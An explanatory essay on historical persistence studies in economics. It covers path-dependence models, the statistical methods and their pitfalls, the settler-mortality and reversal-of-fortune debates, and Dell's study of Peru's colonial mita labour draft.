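# Persistence effects in history: how strongly institutions and early conditions shape long-run outcomes

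## What it means for the past to persist

Historical persistence is the idea that an event or institution can keep shaping a place long after it has ended. Economists and political scientists have studied it intensively since about 2001, mostly by comparing historical records with modern data on income, trust or voting in the same places. They disagree on how old a cause must be. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, count only causes at least a hundred years older than the outcome. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a blog post about a review of the field, uses a cut-off of one decade, which it describes as fairly arbitrary.

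When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many towns accused their Jewish residents of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while other towns did not. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth compared these towns nearly six centuries later and found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in those with a plague-era pogrom. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was also about one and a half times as high there.

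South Korea, by contrast, overcame within two generations whatever in its earlier history had kept it poor. Its income per head, in constant 2010 dollars, rose from about $1,038 in 1960 to $37,048 in 2024, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*. Relative to the US level, it rose from 11 percent in 1970 to nearly three-quarters in 2020, which *Boosting Productivity to Sustain Economic Growth in South Korea* (2025) calls exceptional in economic history.

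The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the German result concerns differences between towns, which could have lasted even if every town had become much more or much less hostile to Jews. But Korea also changed its rank among countries, so some of the conflict remains. *Persistence*, a survey by Voth (2020), who co-wrote the pogrom study, reports that income per head in 1500 still accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in income between countries in 1998. That is a large share after five centuries, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation to other factors.

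### Four ways for the past to matter

A *persistence effect* is a difference between places or groups, caused by a past event or institution, that is still measurable long after the cause has ended. This excludes differences whose cause is still present. A port that was rich in 1400 may be rich now because it still has a good harbour. The Jesuit missions among the Guaraní of South America are a clear example of persistence. Spain and Portugal expelled the order in the eighteenth century, yet Voth cites research by Felipe Valencia Caicedo that finds markedly higher education and income today in the areas where Jesuits had proselytised. Franciscan missions among the same people, which put less emphasis on schooling, had no such lasting effect.

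A *persistent trend* is a change that continues in the same direction largely regardless of the starting point. Birth rates, for example, have fallen over the past two centuries in countries with very different religions, governments and levels of income. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page suggests the settlement of the American West as another possible example. He argues that the gold strike in California affected which region filled up first, but that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California without it.

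In a *path-dependent* process, the final outcome depends on the order of early events and becomes harder to change over time. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle that used it and kept it when he built the first modern railways. Most engineers since then have preferred a broader gauge, but a new line gains from matching the lines it connects to, so each mile of Stephenson's gauge made the next mile more likely. Economists say an option has *increasing returns* when it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applied the idea to political institutions, where a course of action can be almost impossible to reverse once begun.

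*Sensitivity to initial conditions* means that small differences at the start grow into large differences later, as they do in weather. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and within a few simulated months the new run bore no resemblance to the old one. People often confuse this with path dependence, and Page separates the two by the role of chance. Lorenz's equations had no random element, so the starting point determined everything that followed. In a path-dependent process, chance plays a part at every step, and early chance events change the odds of later outcomes without determining them.

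### Three small models

The simplest picture of a persistence effect is a difference that fades. Let x be the gap between one town and the average town, and let each generation pass on a fraction r of it, plus some new disturbance:

x(t+1) = r·x(t) + shock

With r = 0.9, children inherit nine tenths of the gap. The gap halves about every 6.6 generations (its half-life, ln 0.5 / ln 0.9), and after 24 generations 0.9²⁴ of it remains, or about 8 percent. Small changes in r make a large difference over that span. With r = 0.8, half of one percent remains, and with r = 0.98, 62 percent does. Shocks also accumulate, and in the long run they produce a spread between towns more than twice the size of a single generation's shock, which makes the remnant of the medieval gap harder to detect.

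Eight percent can be consistent with a sixfold difference in attacks because the two figures are on different scales. Attacks were rare, and a large ratio between two rare events can go with a weak correlation. Sevilla (2023), in a review also titled *Persistence*, re-analysed seven well-known papers, including the pogrom study, and put that study's standardised effect at 0.11, meaning that one standard deviation more of the historical cause goes with 0.11 standard deviations more of interwar violence. In the model, the correlation between a town's present state and its state 24 generations earlier is also 0.9²⁴, or 0.08. So the German finding, though surprising, requires only about nine-tenths transmission per generation. Voth's figure for national incomes would require more, around r = 0.96, if it reflected only a fading difference. It may well reflect more than that, since some of the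 causes of high income in 1500 could still be operating.

The standard toy model of path dependence is an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and a black, so the next draw favours red by two to one. After two draws, the chance of having added two reds is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, the chance of two blacks is the same, and so is the chance of one of each. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate textbook, contains the proof that every possible count is equally likely after any number of draws, so the long-run share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Within any single run, however, the share settles towards a fixed value.

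Suppose one run has reached 80 red and 40 black. From any starting counts, the final share of red follows a Beta distribution with those counts as its two parameters, according to a theorem in *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016). For 80 and 40, the mean is two thirds and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so red will finish between 58 and 75 percent in 95 of 100 continuations. The first draw moved the expected final share by 17 percentage points, up or down, whereas drawing one more red ball now moves it by less than a third of a point.

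Page warns against treating the urn as the model of path dependence, because only the number of balls of each color matters in it. Three reds followed by a black leave the same urn as a black followed by three reds. The urn shows the hardening but not the effect of order. Order does matter in a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert describes. Some buyers prefer technique A and others prefer B, in each case by two points, and every ten earlier adopters add one point to a technique's value. If thirty A-lovers arrive first, they raise A's value to the thirty B-lovers who follow from 8 points to 11. B is worth only 10 to them, so all sixty buyers choose A. If the B-lovers arrive first, all sixty choose B. If the two groups alternate, the market stays evenly split.

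Sensitivity to initial conditions needs only a line of arithmetic. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1−x), and do the same to the result. Here are two runs, one from 0.300 and one from 0.301:

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
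| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.808 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The two runs are nearly indistinguishable for four steps. They have separated by the eighth, and by the tenth one is near the bottom of the range while the other is well above the middle. A forecast from a slightly wrong starting value is therefore useful for only a few steps. Under the fading rule with r = 0.9, the same initial gap of 0.001 would shrink to 0.00035 by the tenth step.

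### How a persistence study works

A persistence study uses statistics to link a historical event or condition to outcomes in the same places or populations much later. In a 2013 example by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, the past cause is whether a population's ancestors farmed with ploughs, and the later outcome is how many women take part in the labour force today. The proposed mechanism, which Voth traces to the economist Ester Boserup, is that ploughing required upper-body strength, which gave men more bargaining power in the household, and that the resulting ideas about women's place persisted after people stopped farming.

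Researchers also use control variables, which are other factors that might produce the same pattern, such as climate, and compare places that are alike in them. Adding a control can make the estimate worse if the factor is itself a result of the historical cause. If the plough made countries richer, and higher income in turn changed women's work, then holding income constant removes part of the effect being studied.

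The mechanism is usually the weakest part of a persistence study. In *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021) list vague mechanisms among the literature's common faults, along with the compression of history, which means linking a distant cause to the present while skipping the period in between. Voth makes a similar criticism of the research on the plough. Inherited norms would be a poor explanation if gender roles in plough countries looked no more traditional than elsewhere in 1900 and the correlation appeared only after 1950, and evidence on this would have made the original paper more convincing. Researchers can also check a mechanism by studying the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws and in the same economy but whose ancestors had different histories. When Sevilla did this for the plough, the estimated effect was −0.01, practically zero. Any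 lasting effect of the plough therefore seems to be transmitted mostly by something other than parents.

The main statistical tool is the *regression*, which finds the straight-line relationship that best predicts the outcome from the cause and the controls together. Researchers focus on the slope on the cause. In Sevilla's comparison of countries, the standardised slope for the plough was −0.32, meaning that countries one standard deviation higher in ancestral plough use had female participation about a third of a standard deviation lower.

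A *p-value* is the probability of finding a slope at least that steep if cause and outcome were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold protects poorly against repeated testing. Someone who tests twenty unrelated pairs of variables has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result. By Sevilla's calculation, the plough result loses significance if the researchers tested as few as two hypotheses. Readers also tend not to see failed attempts. Voth points out that an equally good story could link early modern witch-hunts to attitudes to women today, and that no paper makes this link, perhaps because somebody looked and found nothing.

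Even a solid correlation may reflect a third factor behind both the supposed cause and the outcome. Researchers can address this with an *instrumental variable*, a factor that shifted the historical cause but affects today's outcome only through that cause. In the plough study, the instrument is the suitability of the soil for different crops, since some crops reward ploughing and others do not. Researchers can test whether soil predicts plough use, but the assumption that soil affects women's work only through the plough is a matter of judgement, and critics of such papers tend to challenge it first.

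A *boundary comparison* (technically, a regression discontinuity) compares places just inside and just outside an old border. *The Importance of History for Economic Development* (Nunn 2009) describes how Melissa Dell used one to study the mita, a system of forced labour that the Spanish ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Altitude, soil and climate should change only gradually across the mita's boundary, while the obligation to send workers changed at once, so a sharp jump in living standards at the boundary is evidence that the mita affected them.

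The last concept, *spatial autocorrelation*, is the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, and it has caused the most trouble. Because of it, many observations may carry only as much information as a few. If a hundred neighbouring villages share a religion, a landscape and a level of income, they are closer to one data point than to a hundred. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) generated pairs of random maps for 250 imaginary towns, with realistic clustering but no connection between the two maps. Without a correction for the clustering, 38 percent of the regressions were significant at the usual threshold, when only about 5 percent should have been. Conley and Kelly also retested thirty published studies for the same problem, and few came near significance, though Voth had judged an earlier version of the criticism greatly exaggerated.

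### How the literature arose

Nunn traces the field to three lines of research on European colonial rule from around 2000. The 2001 article that set it off, by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, argued that institutions from the colonial period explain much of the present gap between rich and poor former colonies. Early follow-ups mostly looked for correlations between a few country-level variables. Later authors collected richer data from archives, studied districts and households, and used instrumental variables and old borders to try to identify causes. They also shifted from asking whether history matters to asking why. Cioni and colleagues counted 75 persistence studies in ten leading economics journals between 2001 and 2020, or 0.6 percent of everything those journals published, with a jump around 2010. The studies averaged about 15 citations a year, twice as many as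 other economic history articles in the same journals, although three papers account for 55 percent of the total and the 2001 article alone had close to 4,500. Political scientists took up the approach after the economists. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2022), in *Historical Persistence*, think researchers now need to study the conditions under which persistence does and does not happen, which most of these papers left aside.

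## Colonial institutions and the wealth of nations

Countries that protect property against seizure tend to be rich. This may be partly because rich countries can afford better courts, and because analysts rate institutions more generously in countries they know are prosperous. To isolate the effect of institutions, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, looked for something that had influenced countries' institutions but was otherwise unconnected with their later economies, and chose the diseases that killed Europeans in the colonies.

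In their argument, Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, as in Canada or New Zealand. These settlers wanted the legal protections of home. In Australia, former convicts pressed for jury trials and elected representatives until the British government gave way. Where Europeans could not safely live, colonial powers set up what the authors call extractive states, whose main purpose was to move resources to the coloniser. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60 percent of their income in the 1920s and 1930s. These arrangements outlived colonial rule, partly because the new rulers found them profitable. In Guatemala, for example, forced labour on coffee estates lasted until 1945.

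Europeans at the time knew the risks. About half of the early settlers in West Africa could expect to die within a year. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island up the Gambia River because it thought the death rate was too high even for convicts. They were sent to Australia instead.

### From death rates to income in two stages

The study covers 64 former colonies. For each one, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how many Europeans would have died per year in a force kept at 1,000 by replacing the dead, so a rate can exceed 1,000. Most of the figures are for soldiers and come from the historian Philip Curtin. The rates range from 8.55 in Australia and New Zealand to 2,940 in Mali. The study measures modern institutions by a commercial index of protection against expropriation, scored from 0 to 10 and averaged over 1985 to 1995, and income by output per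 head in 1995.

The first stage predicts protection from the old death rates, and the second predicts income from that predicted protection:

protection = constant − 0.61 × ln(death rate)

ln(income) = constant + 0.94 × predicted protection

Both slopes are several times larger than their standard errors, which are 0.13 and 0.16. Death rates alone account for 27 percent of the variation in protection.

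Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson illustrate the result with Nigeria and Chile. Nigeria's death rate was 2,004 and Chile's 68.9, a difference of 3.37 in natural logarithms. The first stage therefore predicts that Chile should score about 2.1 points higher on protection, and the actual gap was a little over 2.2 points. Multiplied by 0.94, that gap implies that Chilean institutions could in the long run bring as much as a 7-fold increase in Nigeria's income. Chile was over 11 times as rich. They call the 7-fold figure an upper bound, since part of the gap in the index may be measurement error. Their 2000 working paper attributed about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

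An ordinary regression of income on the index, without the death rates, gives a slope of only 0.52, compared with 0.94 when they are used. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" attributes the difference to noise: the index measures the relevant institutions only roughly, which makes the slope look flatter than it is. That is plausible, but the way the method arrives at 0.94 points to another possible explanation, which is more troubling.

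### What the instrument requires

With one instrument, the estimate is a ratio. Across the 64 countries, each additional unit of log settler mortality is associated with about 0.57 less log income and 0.61 less protection, and dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.94. This calculation attributes the entire relation between old death rates and present income to institutions. If the death rates are related to income in any other way that the control variables miss, the estimate includes that too. The estimate is also unreliable if settler mortality had little effect on institutions, because the divisor is then close to zero.

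Disease is the most obvious other way settler mortality could be connected to income today, since places that killed Europeans may still be unhealthy. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever, which caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics, were much less dangerous to adults who had grown up with them. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at annual rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, while British troops there died at rates of 70 to 170. The rate for British troops in Britain was about 15. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for the prevalence of malaria in 1994, the estimated effect of institutions fell from 0.94 to 0.69 but remained statistically significant. They consider 0.69 too low, because badly governed countries are worse at getting rid of malaria. When they instead used past yellow fever, which is now mostly eradicated, as the instrument, the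 estimate was 0.91.

The estimate also remained significant when certain groups of countries were excluded, though its size changed considerably. Without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand it was 1.28, and without Africa it was 0.58, close to the ordinary regression estimate. Within Africa alone it was not significant.

### Borrowed death rates

In a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) checked the sources for the death rates. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. The original paper had assigned the other 36 countries rates from places judged to have a similar disease environment.

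Some of these borrowed mortality rates are hard to defend. Three French campaigns in western Mali supplied the rates for seven countries. In the first, a yellow fever epidemic killed 49 percent of an expedition in two months, and the authors multiplied that by six to get Mali's annual rate of 2,940 per 1,000. Niger received 400 from the second campaign, and Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda all received 280 from the third. The rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on 19 deaths among bishops. The authors multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match those of French soldiers fighting in Mexico in the 1860s, which makes Chile and Argentina appear more than four times as deadly as the United States. Hong Kong's low rate of 14.9 comes from a force campaigning near Beijing, 1,200 miles away, while British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate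 of 285.

Albouy also objected to mixing the death rates of soldiers in barracks with those of soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and died of disease much more often. The original study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and insecure, which biases the data towards its conclusion.

In their published reply, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) objected that Albouy had discarded almost 60 percent of the sample. Army doctors, naval surgeons and life insurers had recorded mortality in the places he dropped, and for many of those places the independent figures agree with the original ones. They also argued that most colonial campaigns involved little fighting and differed little from ordinary service, and that Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases. Their main fix was to cap every death rate at 250 per 1,000, a nineteenth-century estimate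 of the average for European soldiers in West Africa. They reasoned that few people would settle where a quarter of them would die each year, and that a higher rate could hardly deter them more.

The table sets the competing versions side by side. A slope near zero means that death rates say little about modern institutions.

| Death rates used | Countries | First-stage slope (standard error) | Same, with continent and latitude added | Effect of institutions on income (95% range) |
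|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | −0.61 (0.17) | −0.35 (0.21) | 0.93 (0.66 to 1.72) |
| Albouy: borrowed rates dropped | 28 | −0.59 (0.19) | −0.22 (0.23) | 0.87 (0.58 to 2.01) |
| Albouy: also adjusted for campaigns and labourers | 28 | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.14 (0.26) | 1.02 (no finite limits) |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: capped at 250 | 64 | −0.94 (0.18) | −0.72 (0.26) | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.19) |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: naval data for Latin America, capped | 53 | −0.77 (0.18) | −0.46 (0.22) | 0.94 (0.69 to 1.50) |

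The standard error in the top row is larger than the one published in 2001 because it allows for countries that share a rate. Dropping the borrowed rates barely changes the simple slope, so the basic pattern does not depend on them. But with both of Albouy's corrections and almost any control variable, the data are compatible with institutions having any effect on income, including none.

The cap makes such a difference because the study uses logarithms. On that scale, the gap between Burkina Faso's 280 and Mali's 2,940 is as large as the gap between the United States' 15 and about 157, and the two African figures come from the same part of Mali. Variation of that kind is mostly noise, which is a good reason to remove it. Albouy calls the cap ad hoc and points out that it gives more weight to other doubtful contrasts, such as the one between Argentina and the United States. But the version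 with naval data puts Argentina at about 15, which removes that contrast, and the link remains.

The reply therefore supports the claim only at the level of broad regions. Even Albouy accepts that West Africa and the Caribbean were clearly unhealthy for Europeans, and countries in the unhealthy regions protect property less well today. But the differences between neighbouring countries carry little information, so the study has far fewer than 64 independent observations.

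### What else the settlers brought

Edward Glaeser and three co-authors raised a separate objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), which better data on settler deaths would not answer. They argued that settlers brought above all themselves, including their education. Places with low settler mortality tend to have more schooling as well as better protection of property, and when they tested both together as explanations for income, only schooling mattered. They also doubted that the index measures institutions, since a dictator can earn a high score by choosing to leave investors alone, even though no law or parliament forces him to.

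The two readings differ sharply on South Korea. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the country in the 1960s as an example of the gains from improving institutions. Glaeser and his co-authors argue that it grew and educated its people under a dictatorship, and gained constraints on its rulers afterwards.

Settler death rates are a single instrument, so they cannot separate the effect of institutions from that of schooling. As a partial check, the 2001 study controlled for the share of the population of European descent. This left the estimated effect of institutions at 0.96, and the share itself made no difference. That is evidence against the idea that the presence of Europeans in itself made countries rich, but it does not rule out schooling, because ancestry is a poor measure of it. Albouy thinks the four rich settler countries should not count as evidence, because Europeans brought their whole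 civilisation there and not just their property law.

In 2014, Acemoglu and Robinson returned to the question with Francisco Gallego, using the historical presence of Protestant missionaries as a separate source of differences in schooling. They found that the effect of schooling shrank to roughly what studies of individual wages would suggest, while the effect of institutions persisted. This is the most direct answer to Glaeser, though it still relies on settler mortality to estimate the effect of institutions.

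### The map problem and the Nobel prize

Death rates, institutions and incomes also follow similar geographic patterns. Conley and Kelly calculate that world region and latitude together account for 55 percent of the variation in the study's historical variable and 45 percent in its outcome. When they added three terms describing broad location to one of the study's leading regressions, the coefficient fell by more than half. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) dropped from 4 to 1.5, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

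This result is serious, but it is weaker evidence against the theory than it might seem. Disease varies mainly between large regions, so if the theory is right, most of the difference in institutions should also lie between regions. Removing the regional pattern would then remove much of the real effect along with the spurious one. Conley and Kelly show that the data are not enough to distinguish the effect of settler mortality from that of everything else that separates West Africa from North America. They acknowledge that an insignificant estimate does not mean the effect is absent.

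In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson the Nobel memorial prize in economics for their research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. The prize also recognised their theoretical work on when ruling elites give up power, but it revived the argument over their 2001 evidence. Within days a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), passed on a colleague's complaints about the quality of the data, the weakness of the instrument and selection bias. The post concluded only that the theory may be right but the data are also consistent with other theories. DeLong, in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, points out that the causal claims lack a structural model, an explicit account of how the parts of the economy and the state affect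 one another.

That mild conclusion seems about right, though the figure of 0.94 deserves much less confidence. Extractive colonies are well documented, and it would be surprising if decades of forced labour and arbitrary taxation had no lasting effect.

### Reversal of fortune

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson made a second argument that does not depend on death rates. *Reversal of Fortune* (2002) reported that among the countries Europeans colonised, those that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor. No one recorded national incomes in 1500, so the three economists used population density and the share of people living in towns as proxies. India, Mexico and Peru had cities and dense populations then, while the territories of the present United States, Canada and Australia had few people and hardly any towns.

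"Reversal of Fortune" (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) challenges geographical explanations of wealth by showing that, among former European colonies, places that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer today. Mexico's latitude has not changed since 1500, so if latitude determined prosperity, the ranking should have stayed the same. The paper's explanation is that conquerors found people to tax and put to work in dense, prosperous societies, and room for settlers in sparsely populated ones. The argument works well against fixed geographical advantages, but less well against the idea that a climate can suit one technology and not the next.

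Income in 1500 accounts for a fifth of the variation in income in 1998, which seems to conflict with the reversal, but that figure comes from a comparison that is not limited to former colonies. *Persistence* also mentions research by William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo on regions within Latin American countries. Regions that were ahead before colonisation usually still are, although slavery and other extractive institutions weakened the link.

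Louis Putterman and David Weil (2010) traced where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. Earlier research had found that countries are richer where states and farming have a longer history. According to *Persistence*, these two variables predict income much better when they measure the history of a population's ancestors instead of its territory. The territory of the United States, for instance, had no state-like structures until quite recently, but most Americans descend from people who had lived under states for many centuries. The adjustment changes little in Europe, since 97.5 percent of Europeans descend from people who already lived there in 1500.

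In *Persistence of Fortune* (2014), Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Putterman applied the same adjustment to the reversal. Using the 2002 study's indicators, they confirmed that the economic ranking of colonised territories had reversed, but found no such reversal for people and their descendants. Populations whose ancestors lived in the more developed parts of the world in 1500 tend to be richer today, wherever they now live.

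An example with three imaginary territories shows how the two findings can both be true. The settlers come from a homeland that had a development score of 10 in 1500. Each territory's ancestral score is the average of the scores of the places where its present population's ancestors lived.

| Territory | Score of the place in 1500 | Settlers' share of today's population | Ancestral score | Income today |
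|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old empire | 8 | 20% | 8.4 | 12 |
| Forest | 4 | 0% | 4.0 | 3 |
| Prairie | 2 | 95% | 9.6 | 45 |

Present income has a correlation of −0.61 with the place's score and +0.80 with the ancestral score. The territories are the same in both calculations. The prairie was a poor place that became rich, but the ancestors of the people who live there now were already ahead.

A measure of ancestry also captures the laws, schooling, money, trading connections and habits of dealing with a state that settlers brought with them, so it does not establish that ancestry matters more than institutions. Europeans also went where they expected to survive, so ancestral scores rose most in the places where the settler mortality study predicts good institutions. The two lines of research therefore rely partly on the same migrations, interpreted differently.

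*Persistence* favours the view that norms are passed down, and that long experience of living under a state makes people more willing to obey its rules. But it also cites a study by Sara Lowes and colleagues that does not support this. In central Africa, descendants of people who had lived under the Kuba kingdom behaved no more honestly than their neighbours. The people studied had moved to a city, which may have affected the result.

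The evidence for the reversal itself comes from a small sample. Conley and Kelly retested it with 40 countries. The original regression had a p-value of 0.002, which rose to 0.19 when they added world region and latitude, and to 0.80 with their fuller description of location. The reversal still describes what happened, since Mexico was ahead of Canada and is now behind. But it is much weaker as evidence for a general law, because it may reflect only a handful of regional histories, notably the settlement of North America and Australasia.

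### Technology in 1000 BC

Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong looked much further back in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010). They scored the technology in use on the territory of present-day countries in 1000 BC, at the start of the Christian era and in 1500, using an encyclopaedia of archaeology for the prehistoric dates. Countries with higher scores at any of the three dates are richer today.

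Voth points out in *Persistence* that technology in 1000 BC is a poor predictor of technology and income at the two later dates, which makes it odd that it should predict income now. If each era had passed its advantage to the next, the link should be strongest over the shorter intervals. A weak link to 1500 and a strong one to the present looks more like the result of a constant factor, such as a favourable location, and that would not be a persistence effect.

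The study also follows land rather than people. Few of today's Germans descend from those who lived there in Roman times, and Voth asks how technology adopted by the Cimbri, an ancient tribe from what is now Denmark, could influence technology in Denmark today. The scoring for 1500 also favours Europe. A country earned separate points for ships that had crossed the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Oceans, although those voyages depended on politics and trade as much as on shipbuilding. It also earned points for several kinds of firearms. These choices affect only the scores for 1500, so they cannot explain the result for 1000 BC.

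Location may explain the correlation between ancient technology and the modern outcome. Conley and Kelly found that region and latitude alone account for 73 percent of the variation in the ancient technology scores and 65 percent of the variation in the modern outcome. When they compared countries within the same region and at similar latitudes, the correlation's p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.83.

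## Forced labour in colonial Peru and Java

Much of the debate about persistence has centred on the mita, the Spanish labour draft of 1573 to 1812, because it conscripted men from some Andean districts and not from their neighbours. Neighbouring districts are much more alike than West Africa and North America, which differ in so many ways that no set of control variables is likely to capture them all. A gap today between a conscripted district and its neighbour is therefore better evidence of what forced labour does in the long run.

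The draft sent men to Potosí, which had the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire, and to Huancavelica, which supplied the mercury needed to refine the ore. By the 1570s epidemics had killed many potential workers and pushed up wages. According to Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, the Crown responded by requiring over 200 indigenous communities to keep one-seventh of their adult men at the mines, in rotation. This came to 14,181 men at Potosí and 3,280 at Huancavelica. Some travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages well below subsistence. A community that could not supply enough men had to pay silver to hire replacements. In a 1689 parish census, the ratio of men to women was 22 percent lower in the conscripted districts.

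Officials chose the communities by their distance from the mines and by altitude, because they believed only highlanders could survive heavy labour above 4,000 metres. The eastern and western edges of the conscripted region therefore follow the steep drop from the Andes, and comparing communities across them would mean comparing highlands with lowlands. Dell uses only the part of the boundary that crosses the mountains in southern Peru, where the exempt communities were those farthest from the mines.

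### Measuring a jump at a border

Suppose six villages lie along a road that crosses an old border of this kind, with a prosperous city beyond the exempt end.

| Position | 25 km inside | 15 km inside | 5 km inside | 5 km outside | 15 km outside | 25 km outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70 | 78 | 86 | 104 | 112 | 120 |

The exempt villages have an average income of 112 and the conscripted ones 78, but most of that gap of 34 is due to the exempt villages being closer to the city. On both sides of the border, income rises by 8 for every 10 kilometres towards the city. Extending each side's trend to the border gives 90 on the conscripted side and 100 on the exempt side, so the estimated effect of the draft is 10. The two villages nearest the border differ by 18, but 8 of that comes from the 10 kilometres between them.

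The estimated jump of 10 assumes a straight trend. A curve that steepens near the border could pass through all six points without any jump, and six villages are too few to distinguish such a curve from a straight trend with a jump.

Districts are spread over a map, so Dell had to model a trend in two dimensions, which she did in three ways. One version fits a curved surface to latitude and longitude. Another uses distance to Potosí, once among the largest cities in the world, and the third uses distance to the border. All three adjust for altitude, slope and the quarter of the border closest to each district. Dell left out metropolitan Cusco, which lies on the border, because it may owe some of its wealth to having been the Inca capital.

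The comparison also requires that the two sides were alike before 1573, and the evidence on this is unusually good. Spanish inspectors had just assessed how much tribute each district could afford. Within 50 kilometres of the border, their rates were 2 to 4 percent higher on the side that would be conscripted, which is well within the margin of error. The shares of men, women and boys in the population were also similar, and archaeological surveys show no large difference in the density of settlement. The land inside the border is slightly less rugged, which should have helped the conscripted districts if it had any effect.

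Dell measured present-day living standards using a 2001 survey of household consumption and a 2005 census of the heights of schoolchildren aged six to nine. A child counts as stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the international median for their age. The table gives the estimates for districts within 50 kilometres of the border, with ranges calculated from Dell's standard errors.

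| Control for location | Consumption in mita districts | 95% range | Stunting, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | −28% | −53% to +10% | +8.7 | −0.7 to +18.1 |
| Distance to Potosí | −28% | −40% to −13% | +7.8 | +3.1 to +12.5 |
| Distance to the border | −20% | −33% to −4% | +6.4 | +1.9 to +10.9 |

Dell summarises these and similar estimates as a reduction of about 25 percent in household consumption and an increase of 6 percentage points in childhood stunting, in a region where 40 percent of children are stunted. The stunting estimate uses far more data than the consumption estimate, with about 100,000 children in 185 districts compared with 1,013 households in 52 districts.

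### Why the effect might have lasted

Dell's explanation begins with haciendas, rural estates with a permanently attached labour force, whose owners did not want to lose workers to the mines for a year at a time. Dell argues that the colonial government protected its supply of conscripts by keeping haciendas out of the mita districts and supporting communal village land there instead. In 1689 these districts had one hacienda each on average, about eleven fewer than expected from the comparison across the border. The share of rural taxpayers living on haciendas was still around 20 percentage points lower in 1845. In 1940 the share of the rural population living on them was about 12 points lower, though that estimate is less robust.

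Peru abolished communal tenure in 1821 without giving villagers enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners then took peasant land in the mita districts, sometimes by having a court declare it abandoned and sometimes by rustling cattle and intimidating people into signing bills of sale. Peasant rebellions followed in the 1910s and 1920s. Outside the mita boundary, long-established landowners had secure property and political connections, which they used to get roads built. Mita districts now have about 20 metres of regional road per square kilometre, and Dell's estimates imply they would have roughly 30 metres more without the mita.

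Poor roads make it harder to sell crops. In the region, 17 percent of farming households sell any of their produce, and the share is an estimated 7 to 23 percentage points lower in mita districts than outside them. The estimates vary this much because market participation rises steeply near the border, and a flexible trend absorbs much of that rise, as the curve would in the six-village example. Schooling probably does not explain much of today's gap. In 1876, when average literacy in the region was 3.6 percent, the rate was about 2 percentage points lower in mita districts, but by 2001 there was no clear difference in years of education.

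The evidence for this chain is uneven. The shortage of haciendas in 1689 is large and precisely estimated, but Dell offers the step from haciendas to public goods as a hypothesis. Among the exempt districts, those with twice as many haciendas per head in 1689 have, on average, only about 2.5 percent higher consumption today, a difference not clearly distinct from zero. The evidence for the step from roads to markets is a correlation. In districts with above-average paved roads, 33 percent of farming households sell produce, compared with 13 percent elsewhere.

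Haciendas also depended on coerced labour, so there were forced workers on both sides of the border. Dell argues that large landowners, for their own reasons, shielded their peasants from an even more extractive state. This contradicts Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff's well-known theory that unequal landholding held Latin America back. Their theory compares large estates with secure small farms, which Dell thinks were never a realistic alternative in Peru.

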